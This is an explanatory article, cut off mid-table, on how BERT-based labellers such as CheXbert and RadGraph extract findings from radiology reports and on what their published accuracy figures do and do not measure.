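# BERT models for extracting findings from radiology reports: reliability and limits

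## What is a finding in a radiology report, and how does BERT read one?

A radiology report is a radiologist's written interpretation of an X-ray, CT or other scan for the doctor who ordered it. Most of it is free text, which a database cannot count or sort. Since Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers have used it and versions of it trained on medical text to turn reports into structured data. A program that does this, called a labeller, assigns a status to each finding on a fixed list, such as "pneumonia: absent" or "fracture: present". A finding here is any observation or diagnosis that a radiologist may affirm, deny, hedge or leave out.

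### The report and its denials

Layouts vary between hospitals, but professional bodies recommend a similar structure. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests clinical information first, then the findings, then an impression. The clinical information, often headed "indication", gives the reason for the scan. The findings section describes what the radiologist saw. The impression gives the conclusion, with a specific diagnosis where possible and a list of possible diagnoses where not. An indication such as "rule out pneumonia" names a disease that nobody has yet found, so a labeller that reads the wrong section is more likely to record that disease as a finding.

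The findings section also lists more absent abnormalities than the impression does. *A self-supervised text-vision framework for automated brain abnormality detection* (Wood, Guilhem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a brain MRI report whose findings section rules out masses and haemorrhage before it describes a stroke, while its summary mentions only the stroke.

Radiology reports very often state that a finding is absent, partly because radiologists are told to do so. The Canadian Association of Radiologists, in its *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010), tells them to answer the referring doctor's question directly. If the doctor asked about pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the image shows none, they should write "there is no evidence of pneumothorax". Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022), in *Making the Most of Text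 Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, point out that captions for ordinary photographs, by contrast, rarely mention things that aren't in the picture.

In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) ran an early negation detector, NegEx, over 42,160 clinical reports of ten types. It marked between 39% and 83% of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report, and radiologists negated observations more often than other doctors did. For pneumothorax the figure was 98%, so searching a hospital archive for that word will retrieve mostly patients who did not have one. These are the program's own counts, but doctors who checked 813 of its negations agreed with 97% of them.

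### What hospitals and researchers want the labels for

*A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) grouped 164 studies by purpose. Some teams wanted to triage reports or detect recommendations for a follow-up scan. Others audited how departments communicate critical findings, or assembled groups of patients for research. Very few of the systems had reached clinical use by then. There is still a clear case for alerts, because the American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax and badly misplaced tubes among the findings that may call for more than a routine report.

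The largest use is probably training image classifiers, programs that diagnose from the image itself. These need many thousands of labelled images, and Wood and colleagues note that hospitals find it hard to justify radiologists' time for labelling them by hand. The archive already stores a report with each image, so a labeller can extract the labels from the report. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) used this method in *CheXpert* to label 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Researchers still use the collection. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) works with its images and their uncertain labels, and *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) includes it among six public chest X-ray datasets.

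### Four statuses

An invented chest report reads, "Small left pleural effusion. No evidence of pneumothorax. Possible pneumonia at the right lung base." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. A labeller should return the following.

| Finding | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | "Small left pleural effusion" | Positive (present) |
| Pneumothorax | "No evidence of pneumothorax" | Negative (absent) |
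| Pneumonia | "Possible pneumonia" | Uncertain |
| Fracture | None | Blank |

The first three are assertion statuses, which record what the radiologist asserted about a finding. Blank means that the report doesn't mention the finding. The CheXpert labels, drawn up by Irvin and colleagues, have 14 categories. Thirteen can take any of the four statuses, and the last, "No Finding", is either positive or blank. It is blank here because the report describes an effusion.

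Users easily confuse negative labels with blank ones. The label frequency table in *CheXpert* has no column for blank, and it counts 95.87% of studies as negative for fracture. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports the same labeller's output on 190,460 reports from the same collection, with 1.03% labelled negative for fracture and 94.85% left blank. In nearly all of the studies that *CheXpert* counts as negative, then, the radiologist wrote nothing about fractures. That usually means there was no fracture to mention, but a radiologist who is looking for pneumonia may well pass over an old broken rib.

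### The rules that came first

The first labelling tools did not use language models. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, the detector behind the counts above. NegEx searches for 35 phrases in sentences where another program has already marked the findings. Some phrases, such as "no evidence of", cause it to mark any finding up to five words away as negated. Others, such as "gram negative" (a class of bacteria), only look like negation, so NegEx does not use them to negate findings.

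A negating word's negation scope is the stretch of text it applies to, and NegEx approximates this by counting words. In "This is not the source of the infection", the word "infection" falls within five words of "not", so NegEx marks it absent, although the patient has one. In a long list of negated findings, the later items fall outside the five-word window, so NegEx wrongly marks them present.

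*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses grammar instead of a word count to detect negation. The program parses each sentence into a graph of grammatical relations, then follows the links from the finding to see whether they lead to a negating word. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", "effusion" is too far from "clear" for the five-word window, but the graph connects the two directly. On a public set of 977 radiology reports, 96.1% of the negations that NegBio flagged were real, against 70.6% for a later version of NegEx, though NegBio missed slightly more negations. NegBio's weak point is its parser, which often failed on the strings of nouns without a verb that radiologists often write.

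The CheXpert labeller of Irvin and colleagues builds on this approach and works in three stages.

1. It searches the impression for phrases that radiologists have listed for each category. A phrase list arranged by the same categories, in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), gives the flavour: "effusion" or "pleural fluid" for pleural effusion, and the stem "opaci" for lung opacity.
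2. It classifies each mention by rules for uncertainty, then rules for negation, then further rules for uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would otherwise trigger the negation rule for "exclude".
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the category positive; failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negated mention makes it negative. A category without any mention stays blank.

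Because of the second stage's default, the labeller marks a denied finding as positive wherever the rules have a gap. Smit and colleagues found that it labelled fracture as positive in the sentence "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". Gaps in the phrase list, by contrast, cause the labeller to miss findings that are present. The list contained "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone, so the labeller left cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) blank for a report that began a sentence with "Heart is mildly enlarged". Developers can fix each gap as they find it, but radiologists phrase findings in a great many ways.

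### BERT, step by step

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a model without rules of this kind. It learns first from text and then from labelled examples. The second sentence of the invented report, "No evidence of pneumothorax.", illustrates the steps.

BERT reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. Boecking and colleagues show that ClinicalBERT, a 2019 version of the model for hospital text, splits "pneumothorax" into p-ne-um-oth-orax but keeps "pneumonia" whole. With that vocabulary, the sentence becomes nine tokens: three words, five fragments and a full stop. The software adds a CLS (for "classification") token at the start and a separator token at the end. BERT then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and position.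 In the smaller of the two original BERT models, each vector has 768 numbers.

**Attention in both directions.** The vectors pass through 12 layers. In each one, the model recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the input. From each token's vector it computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and the result for token i is

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d).

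Here d is the length of the query vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A large a_ij means that token j contributes heavily to the new vector of token i. Since j runs over the whole input, the fragments of "pneumothorax" can take up information from "No" on their left or, in "pneumothorax is unlikely", from "unlikely" on their right. This mechanism is not limited to a five-word window and does not depend on a parser, which could fail. But the weights depend entirely on training, so they are not guaranteed to favor the right tokens.

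The first round of training, called masked language modelling, needs no labels. It picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the model to predict them from the rest. Of the chosen tokens, 80% are replaced with a mask, 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged, because masks do not appear in real use. Training minimises the average of −log p(hidden token | visible text), which is small when the model gives the true token a high probability. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and RadBERT were trained further on biomedical or clinical text.

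Suppose the mask covers the first word, leaving "___ evidence of pneumothorax". A model trained on many radiology reports will predict "No" and will nearly always be right. This shows that it has learned how radiologists usually write, but does not directly test whether it has learned that "no" marks the finding as absent.

**The CLS token and fine-tuning.** To classify a text, BERT needs one vector for the whole of it, and the final vector of the CLS token serves as that summary. Devlin and colleagues caution that it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until fine-tuning, the second round of training, which uses labelled examples. For a labeller, the developers add a small output layer per finding. It multiplies the CLS vector c by a table of weights W, four rows of 768 numbers, and converts the four results into probabilities:

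p = softmax(Wc).

For pneumothorax in the invented report, a well-trained model might give a probability of 0.97 to negative and 0.01 to each of the other three statuses. Training compares these outputs with the correct labels and adjusts all the model's weights, both the pretrained ones and those in the new output layers. CheXbert, the labeller by Smit and colleagues, has this design, with one output layer for each of the 14 CheXpert categories. It takes the report as a single sequence, and all 14 layers use the same summary vector.

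The original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens because it learned position vectors only up to that number. Longer inputs also require more computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so four times the length means sixteen times the comparisons. The limit hardly matters for chest X-ray impressions, since Smit and colleagues found only 3 among 190,460 that exceeded it. Whole reports, which include the findings section, are longer, and a medical term that is split into five fragments counts as five tokens. If a text exceeds the limit, the user has to cut it or feed it in parts.

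### Encoder and generative models

BERT is an encoder model, which turns text into vectors for classification rather than generating text. Generative language models such as GPT and Llama produce text one token at a time, and in the standard design each token can draw only on those to its left. When such a model processes "pneumothorax is unlikely", it computes the vectors for "pneumothorax" without using "unlikely", although the vectors for later tokens can combine information from both. Devlin and colleagues considered this one-way design a handicap, and in 2018 their model beat a GPT of the same size on a set of general language tasks, with an average score of 79.6 against 75.1. Today's generative models are vastly larger. For labelling, the practical difference is that an encoder needs labelled examples before it can do anything useful, and can then return only the statuses on its list.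 A generative model can work from written instructions alone and take on a new finding the same day, but its answer is text, which may not follow the requested format.

### Counting the errors

Evaluators score a labeller against a reference standard, the labels they treat as correct, which usually come from doctors. In the first NegEx study, three physicians judged 1,235 mentions of findings and diseases in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, and the program had to classify each finding or disease as absent or not. The counts below are derived from the totals and percentages Chapman and colleagues published.

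| | Physicians: absent | Physicians: not absent |
|---|---|---|
| NegEx: absent | 267 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) |
| NegEx: not absent | 76 (false negatives) | 843 (true negatives) |

- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the program's "absent" verdicts that were correct: 267 / (267 + 49) = 84.5%.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of truly absent findings that it caught: 267 / (267 + 76) = 77.8%.
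- Specificity is the share of the remaining findings that it correctly left alone: 843 / (843 + 49) = 94.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 81.0%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot buy a good F1 with one of them alone.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 86.2%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, would be 89.9%. That figure overstates performance, because a program that never marked anything absent would still score 72.2%, with a balanced accuracy of 50% and a recall of zero.

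Precision and F1 also depend on how common the target is. If the test had contained ten times as many findings that were not absent, and NegEx's error rates had stayed the same, its false positives would have risen to 490 and its precision would have dropped to 35%. Its sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy would not have changed.

In these formulas, "positive" means the status the evaluator is testing for, which was "absent" in the NegEx study. A four-status labeller can therefore have several F1 scores on the same reports. Irvin and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 reports. Pooled across all categories, its F1 scores were 0.969 for detecting any mention of a finding, 0.952 for detecting negation and 0.848 for detecting uncertainty.

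## How is a BERT model trained to label reports?

Smit and colleagues (2020) trained CheXbert, a BERT labeller, first on the output of the rule-based CheXpert labeller and then on a much smaller set of reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. Researchers still compare newer labellers with it. *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (Fytas, Breger and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer labeller using CheXbert's scoring method so that readers could compare the results.

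### Fourteen heads and one loss

CheXbert adds 14 output layers, or heads, to the smaller of the two original BERT models. Twelve heads cover abnormalities, one covers support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and one covers "No Finding". Thirteen heads have four possible statuses and one has two. Each status has a row of 768 weights, so the heads have 54 rows, or about 41,000 weights, compared with roughly 110 million in BERT itself. Nearly everything the model learns about wording is therefore stored in BERT, which all the heads share.

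For each report, training adds up the cross-entropy losses of the 14 heads:

L = Σ_k −log p_k(y_k),

where y_k is the correct status for category k and p_k(y_k) is the probability that head k gives it. Suppose that, for the invented report, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.97 for pneumothorax and "uncertain" a probability of 0.40 for pneumonia. Pneumothorax then adds 0.03 to the loss and pneumonia adds 0.92, so the next adjustment of the weights mostly improves the answer on pneumonia.

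This design has two weaknesses. First, each head predicts its label separately, so CheXbert could in principle mark both "No Finding" and pleural effusion as positive. The CheXpert labeller can't do that, because it derives "No Finding" from the other categories. Second, the sum gives every report equal weight, although most labels are blank. For "Pleural Other", a catch-all for abnormalities of the lung's lining other than effusions, the 190,460 training reports include only 210 negative labels.

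### What each set of labels added

The 190,460 reports are impressions from the Stanford collection, with labels from the CheXpert labeller. Smit and colleagues trained on 85% of them and used the rest to choose which version of the model to keep. For the second stage, they used the 1,000 Stanford reports on which Irvin and colleagues had tested the rules. Two radiologists had labelled these reports and settled their disagreements by discussion. Smit and colleagues trained on 750 of them and used the other 250 to choose the version.

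The test used 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which supplied none of the training reports. For each category, the evaluators computed separate F1 scores for positive, negative and uncertain, then averaged them, weighting each by how often that status occurs. The overall score is the unweighted average over the 14 categories, so "Pleural Other" counts as much as pleural effusion. Blank has no F1 score, but wrongly returning blank lowers a labeller's recall on the status it missed.

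| Labels used in training | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Radiologists only | 0.705 (0.680–0.725) |
| CheXpert labeller only | 0.755 (0.731–0.774) |
| CheXpert labeller, then radiologists | 0.775 (0.753–0.795) |
| The same, with backtranslation | 0.795 (0.772–0.815) |
| The same, starting from BlueBERT (the final CheXbert) | 0.798 (0.775–0.816) |
| For comparison: the CheXpert labeller itself | 0.743 (0.719–0.764) |

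BlueBERT is a BERT model with further training on biomedical abstracts and hospital notes.

On this test, a model trained on 750 careful labels did worse than one trained on about 162,000 flawed labels. Fine-tuning the whole model also mattered a great deal. When Smit and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained only the heads on the radiologists' labels, F1 fell to 0.286. This supports Devlin and colleagues' warning that the CLS vector means little before fine-tuning.

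The evidence is stronger for the full training method than for its individual steps. CheXbert beat the CheXpert labeller by 0.055 (95% interval 0.039 to 0.070) and came close to a radiologist's score of 0.805 on the same reports. The steps after the first two rows each add 0.02 or less, and their intervals overlap. The intervals come from resampling the test reports, so they don't include variation between training runs. A model that started from BlueBERT and used only the radiologists' labels, with backtranslation, reached 0.770, so the automatic labels weren't needed to beat the rule-based CheXpert labeller.

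The released model differs from the one that produced these scores. According to the documentation published with their code, Smit and colleagues trained the released model on about 187,000 automatically labelled MIMIC-CXR reports, then on 1,000 radiologist-labelled reports from the same collection. Fytas and colleagues warn that these 1,000 may overlap with the 687 test reports. If they do, the released model's score on that test will be too high.

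The released program writes 1 for positive, 0 for negative and −1 for uncertain, and it records blank (not mentioned) as a missing value. A user who fills the missing values with zeros, a common step in data cleaning, labels every unmentioned finding as negative.

### Backtranslation

Backtranslation means translating a text into another language and back again, which produces a reworded version that can keep the original's labels. Smit and colleagues doubled their set of radiologist-labelled reports by translating them into German and back with a Facebook translation system. They also tried Russian, but the translations did not keep the meaning. Translation through German turned "multiple right-sided rib fractures" into "several rib fractures of the right side" and "left clavicle" into "left collarbone". It also turned "chest" into "breast" and "atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung)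 into the non-word "ateltasia".

A physician checked 100 translated reports and found that 60 fully kept the meaning of the original, 26 had minor errors and 14 had a major change or loss of meaning. At that rate, about 105 of the 750 translated training reports would have errors that serious. The paper gives the physician's counts in its appendix, but its main text reports that the physician validated the translations as faithful.

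Some of these changes leave the label correct. One translation dropped the words saying that a pacemaker was "in place", but the label "positive" for support devices is still right. Losing a "no" would be worse, because the model would then train on a statement that disease is present, labeled "negative". The extra wordings seem to have helped more than the errors hurt, since F1 rose by 0.024 for the model trained on radiologists' labels alone and by 0.020 for the one trained on both kinds of labels.

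### How a copy can outdo the rules

The model trained only on the CheXpert labeller's output scored slightly higher than the labeller itself, 0.755 against 0.743. This seems odd at first, because training rewards the model for reproducing every label, including the wrong ones.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out conditions under which this can happen. They give each text x a neighbourhood N(x), for example its fluent paraphrases, and measure how often a model f changes its answer within it:

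r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x)).

A model with a low r treats paraphrases alike. If a wrongly labelled text has many correctly labelled neighbours, the model can reproduce the wrong label only by getting the neighbours wrong too, which raises its training loss. The loss is lower if the model gets the neighbours right and doesn't reproduce the wrong label.

Whether a model improves on the rule that labeled its training data also depends on the kind of model. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a rule marks any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. A model that only counts words can fit those labels perfectly by putting all its weight on the two words, learning nothing beyond the rule. A classifier built on a pretrained BERT-type sentence model does better than the rule because its representations already place similar sentences close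 together.

Applying this to radiology is an inference, but it fits the errors that Smit and colleagues describe. The training reports presumably contain many denials that the rules labelled correctly. The model trained on those labels correctly labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", which the rules had got wrong, and recognised the misspelling "cariomegaly", which the rules left blank.

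Gaps in the phrase list are harder to overcome. The list for support devices lacked "jugular introducer", a tube placed in a neck vein, so the rules marked support devices as blank in a report that mentioned one. The model trained on the rules' labels did the same, and it also repeated their failure to connect "heart is mildly enlarged" with cardiomegaly. In Lang and colleagues' theory, a rule that finds no match gives no label, and training skips that text. The CheXpert labeller instead gives the label "blank", which the model trains on as an answer. Each report with an unlisted phrase therefore trains the model to ignore that phrase, and few neighbouring reports have labels that contradict this. After training on the radiologists' labels, CheXbert handled both examples correctly.

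The copy also made new errors. It marked "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" as uncertain, probably because of the "and/or", while the rules had correctly marked it positive. Across the 9,618 labels of the Boston test (687 reports times 14 categories), the copy got only 8 more labels right than the rules did, with 14 more correct negatives, 16 more correct uncertain labels and 22 fewer correct positives. CheXbert got 131 more right than the rules, so most of the improvement came after the model was trained on human labels.

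In *CheXpert++*, McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained ClinicalBERT on single sentences, using only labels from the rule-based CheXpert labeller. The model matched that labeller 99.81% of the time on sentences it had not seen. A clinician then judged a sample of the disagreements without knowing which program had produced which label, preferring the model's label in 60% of cases and the rules' label in 27%, and finding both wrong in 12%. But the two disagreed on only about 0.19% of labels, so the net gain would be roughly six labels in 10,000. Where they agree, the model repeats any mistakes the rules make. One further round of training, on labels that took a clinician about three hours to produce, helped far more. Afterwards, the model's accuracy on a separate set of 540 sentences was about 8% higher than that of the rules.

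### The weak categories

CheXbert's scores average 0.798 but vary widely between categories. The table lists some of its scores on the Boston reports next to F1 scores that Irvin and colleagues reported earlier for the CheXpert labeller, which measure how well it detects any mention of a category in Stanford reports.

| Category | CheXbert F1 | Rules: F1 for noticing a mention | Positive share of training labels |
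|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural Other | 0.534 | 0.850 | 1.3% |
| No Finding | 0.640 | 0.769 | 8.8% |
| Lung Lesion | 0.664 | 0.896 | 3.7% |
| Fracture | 0.791 | 0.975 | 3.9% |
| Pneumonia | 0.835 | 0.992 | 2.4% |
| Pleural Effusion | 0.919 | 0.996 | 40.4% |
| Atelectasis | 0.940 | 0.998 | 15.7% |

The three categories where CheXbert is weakest are also the three where the rules were worst at detecting mentions. Rarity alone does not explain the low scores, since fracture and pneumonia are about as rare as lung lesion and score much higher. The model may have learned to miss the same mentions as the rules, or the categories may be too loosely defined for any labeller to do well. Both explanations are plausible for "Lung Lesion". Fytas and colleagues point out that the CheXpert labeller uses it as an umbrella term for masses, nodular opacities and carcinomas, yet has no rule for the words "lung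 lesion". "No Finding" is prone to error for another reason, since missing a single abnormality anywhere in the report makes it wrong.

The radiologists' labels did not improve the score for every finding. CheXbert scored 0.151 higher than the rules on pneumonia and 0.120 higher on fracture, but 0.019 lower on lung lesion and 0.021 lower on lung opacity. The two decreases are small enough to be chance. The score for "Pleural Other" is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.372 to 0.671. Anyone using the "Lung Lesion" label to find patients with lung nodules in an archive should therefore check it by hand first.

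### Marking words instead of whole reports

CheXbert labels "small left pleural effusion" as "pleural effusion: positive", omitting the size and side. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, kept such details by labelling the words of the report and the links between them. Each entity, a word or short phrase with clinical content, is labelled as Anatomy, Observation: Definitely Present, Observation: Uncertain or Observation: Definitely Absent. Three relations connect the entities. Located At links an observation to a body part, Modify links a describing word to the word it describes, and Suggestive Of links one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it.

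Under this scheme, an annotator could mark the invented report from the previous section as follows.

| Word | Entity type | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| small | Observation: Definitely Present | modifies "effusion" |
| left | Anatomy | modifies "pleural" |
| pleural | Anatomy | none of its own |
| effusion | Observation: Definitely Present | located at "pleural" |
| pneumothorax | Observation: Definitely Absent | none |
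| pneumonia | Observation: Uncertain | located at "base" |
| right, lung | Anatomy | each modifies "base" |
| base | Anatomy | none of its own |

"No" and "possible" need no marks, because their effect shows in the status of "pneumothorax" and "pneumonia".

Three radiologists annotated the data. The 500 development reports, all from MIMIC-CXR, contain 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, or about 29 entities and 22 relations per report. A radiologist labeling a report for CheXbert makes 14 decisions, so the main drawback of the word-level approach is the extra annotation work.

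The simplest model that Jain and colleagues tried used one BERT model to tag each token as the beginning of, inside or outside an entity, and a second to classify the relations between entities. On Boston reports, it reached an F1 of only 0.468 for relations. Their best model used a framework called DyGIE++ with PubMedBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text. DyGIE++ builds a vector for each candidate stretch of words from BERT's token vectors, then learns to classify the stretches and the relations between them at the same time. It reached 0.805 with the original BERT and 0.823 with PubMedBERT, so most of the gain came from the framework.

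The test set had 50 reports from each hospital, and two radiologists annotated each report independently. The table shows the best model's F1 and, for comparison, the F1 of one radiologist's annotations scored against the other's.

| | Boston: model | Boston: radiologists | Stanford: model | Stanford: radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entities | 0.940 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| Observation: Definitely Absent | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.960 |
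| Observation: Uncertain | 0.700 | 0.953 | 0.714 | 0.757 |
| All relations | 0.823 | 0.947 | 0.725 | 0.745 |
| Located At | 0.861 | 0.949 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Suggestive Of | 0.685 | 0.830 | 0.588 | 0.592 |

A relation counts as correct only if the model identifies the exact words of both entities, gives both the right type and names the right relation, so a mistake about one entity makes every relation attached to it wrong. On the Stanford reports, the model comes close to the radiologists, mainly because the radiologists often disagreed with each other. Their kappa for relations, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.841 on the Boston reports and 0.397 on the Stanford reports. Some of these disagreements hardly matter to a reader. In "bands of coarse linear opacity", one annotator attached "bands", "coarse" and "linear" directly to "opacity", while the other linked the words in a chain.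 The gap between the model and the radiologists is larger on the Boston reports, especially for uncertain observations, although that score is based on only about 43 of them.

### What the two designs can and cannot express

The clearest advantage of marking words is that it captures location and severity. RadGraph can distinguish a small left effusion from a large right one, and CheXbert can't. But RadGraph has no separate category for severity. It labels "small", "acute" and "coarse" all as observations that modify other observations, so a user who wants to grade effusions from small to large has to write a word list.

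Whole-report labellers and RadGraph both have trouble with reports that describe several lesions. A whole-report labeller returns one status per category, so a report with a healing rib fracture and a new one gets a single "fracture: positive". RadGraph keeps each mention separate, but none of its three relations means "the same lesion as", so counting mentions can include one nodule twice. Its scheme also doesn't prescribe one correct annotation for some plural phrases, such as "right greater than left pleural effusions".

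CheXbert has no label for findings outside its list, but Smit and colleagues note that a report may describe one if "No Finding" and all 13 other categories are blank. RadGraph can mark any observation, including rare ones, though Jain and colleagues found that their model made mistakes on rarer terms such as "fat pad".

Neither design originally recorded change over time, although radiologists routinely compare a scan with the previous one. CheXbert's categories have no status for "worse" or "resolved". In *RadGraph2*, Khanna, Dejl and colleagues (2023) added entity types for conditions that appear, worsen, improve or resolve, for devices that staff insert, move or remove, and for no change. They annotated 800 reports, and their best model reached a relation F1 of 0.883 on Boston reports and 0.742 on Stanford ones. These scores are weak evidence of how well the model handles rarer changes,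 because the two test sets together contain only one example of a condition that resolved. The scheme also has no way to mark a change the radiologist is unsure about. *RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, 2025) provides another large set of expert annotations of entities and relations.

Many users want the short list of statuses that CheXbert returns, and converting RadGraph's marked words into that list takes another set of rules. Fytas and colleagues wrote such rules for 13 of the CheXpert categories. The rules search RadGraph's output for patterns such as "enlarged" located at "heart", and take the finding's status from the observation. In "normal heart size", RadGraph marks "normal" as definitely present, so a further rule has to label cardiomegaly as negative. If RadGraph fails to mark a word, the rules have nothing to match and the finding stays blank.

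On the same 687 Boston reports and with the same scoring, the word-based system's 13 F1 scores average 0.779, against 0.810 for CheXbert excluding "No Finding". The comparison somewhat favours CheXbert because it had trained on 750 reports with exactly these labels. The word-based system also has a practical advantage that the scores do not measure. It can show the words behind each label, so a radiologist can check a doubtful label without rereading the report.

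## What do published accuracy figures measure?

A published accuracy figure measures agreement with a reference standard, and it can change a lot when the standard changes. Smit and colleagues trained a BERT model to reproduce the output of the rule-based CheXpert labeller. The model had an F1 of 0.977 against the labeller's output on held-back Stanford reports, but only 0.755 against a radiologist's labels on the Boston reports. The reports also differed, but most of the drop comes from the change of standard, because the labeller itself would match its own output perfectly on any hospital's reports, yet it scored only 0.743 against the Boston radiologist.

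### Who decides the right answer

The most careful reference standards come from several doctors who label each report separately and then settle their disagreements. In *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* (Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues, 2021), two neuroradiologists marked each of 3,000 brain MRI reports as normal or abnormal, and a third helped to decide where they differed. Three neuroradiologists labelled 2,000 reports for seven specific types of abnormality, and a fourth helped to resolve disagreements.

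The way a panel combines its readers' opinions also affects the result. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* compares panels of three radiologists who each read 1,100 chest X-rays. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For oedema, alpha was 0.23 between two single readers, 0.30 between two panels that took a majority vote, and 0.44 between two panels that discussed their differences. For fractures, alpha was higher when panels counted a finding that any one reader reported (0.75) than when they took a majority vote (0.64), because most disagreements arose when one reader missed a subtle fracture. The same rule gave no improvement for airspace opacity, where readers disagreed about what counts as abnormal. These radiologists were reading images, which leave more room for disagreement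 than written reports do.

The reference labels used to test a report labeller can describe either the report or the image. Wood and colleagues tested their BioBERT-based labeller against both. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC for telling normal from abnormal was 0.991 against labels that neuroradiologists assigned from the reports, and 0.014 lower against labels they assigned from the scans. The drop exceeded 0.02 for atrophy, vascular abnormalities and encephalomalacia (permanent damage to brain tissue). Part of the reason is that a radiologist may write "stable findings" without listing them again, so even a perfect reading of the report will not match the labels from the scan.

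*Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* gives a rough idea of how much error comes from the report and how much from the labeller. It compares normal-or-abnormal labels for 1,344 chest X-rays with the majority view of three radiologists who read the images. Labels extracted from the original reports by a program and then corrected by hand agreed with the majority 98.4% of the time, so the reports were a good substitute for a panel on this simple question. The program's uncorrected labels agreed 97.0% of the time.

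Sometimes a program supplies the reference answers against which accuracy is measured. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of extracting 14 items from each of 2,923 structured CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. To create the reference answers, a rule-based extractor first filled in the 40,922 entries. Two radiologists then reviewed only the 769 entries that the extractor had flagged as not fitting the template, and the extractor's other entries counted as correct.

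The extractor was also one of the systems tested, so any entry it wrongly accepted still counted as correct. The same was true for the best system in the study, which copied the extractor's accepted entries and sent only the flagged ones to a generative language model. Its 99.8% accuracy is therefore partly a result of the study's design. Fink and colleagues checked 400 accepted entries and found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. At that rate, there could still be up to about 300 errors among the roughly 40,000 accepted entries.

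Other studies score labelling programs against the programs' own majority vote, as one comparison on children's reports did. This takes little work, but a correct answer is counted as an error when the other programs share a mistake.

### One radiologist against another

CheXbert's F1 on the Boston reports is 0.798, only 0.007 below the 0.805 that Smit and colleagues call the radiologist benchmark. Two radiologists labelled those 687 reports. The study used one radiologist's labels as the reference for all the programs, and scored the other radiologist against them to get the benchmark. Both F1 scores therefore measure agreement with a single reader, not how often CheXbert or the second radiologist was right. Smit and colleagues list the single-reader reference among their study's limitations.

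The benchmark cannot even tell us which radiologist made more mistakes. For any one status,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. If the two radiologists swapped roles, the false positives would become false negatives and the F1 would stay the same. Only the weights used to average the scores would shift slightly.

A program can score higher than a second reader, so the small gap may leave more room for improvement than Smit and colleagues suggest. Suppose two radiologists each get 5% of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently of each other. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of labels, while a program that made no mistakes would agree with either of them on 95%. A program can therefore beat the second reader by being more accurate, but it can also do so by reproducing the reference reader's habits, and the score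 does not distinguish between the two.

The difference in F1 between CheXbert and the second radiologist is too small to rank them. A change of 0.10 in one of the 14 categories moves the overall F1 by 0.007, and the score for "Pleural Other" is uncertain by more than 0.10. The radiologist had the higher F1, but CheXbert matched the reference on 118 more of the 9,618 labels, including 56 more blanks and 56 more positives. This count includes matching blanks, which have no F1 of their own, and gives common categories more weight than rare ones.

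### What a weighted F1 can hide

CheXbert's score in each category weights the F1 for each status by how often that status occurs. If n_s is the number of reports to which the reference gives status s, then

weighted F1 = Σ_s n_s F1_s / Σ_s n_s.

Suppose that a test set has 100 positive, 300 negative and 10 uncertain reports for some finding.

| Status | Reports | F1 | Reports × F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
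| Positive | 100 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Negative | 300 | 0.98 | 294 |
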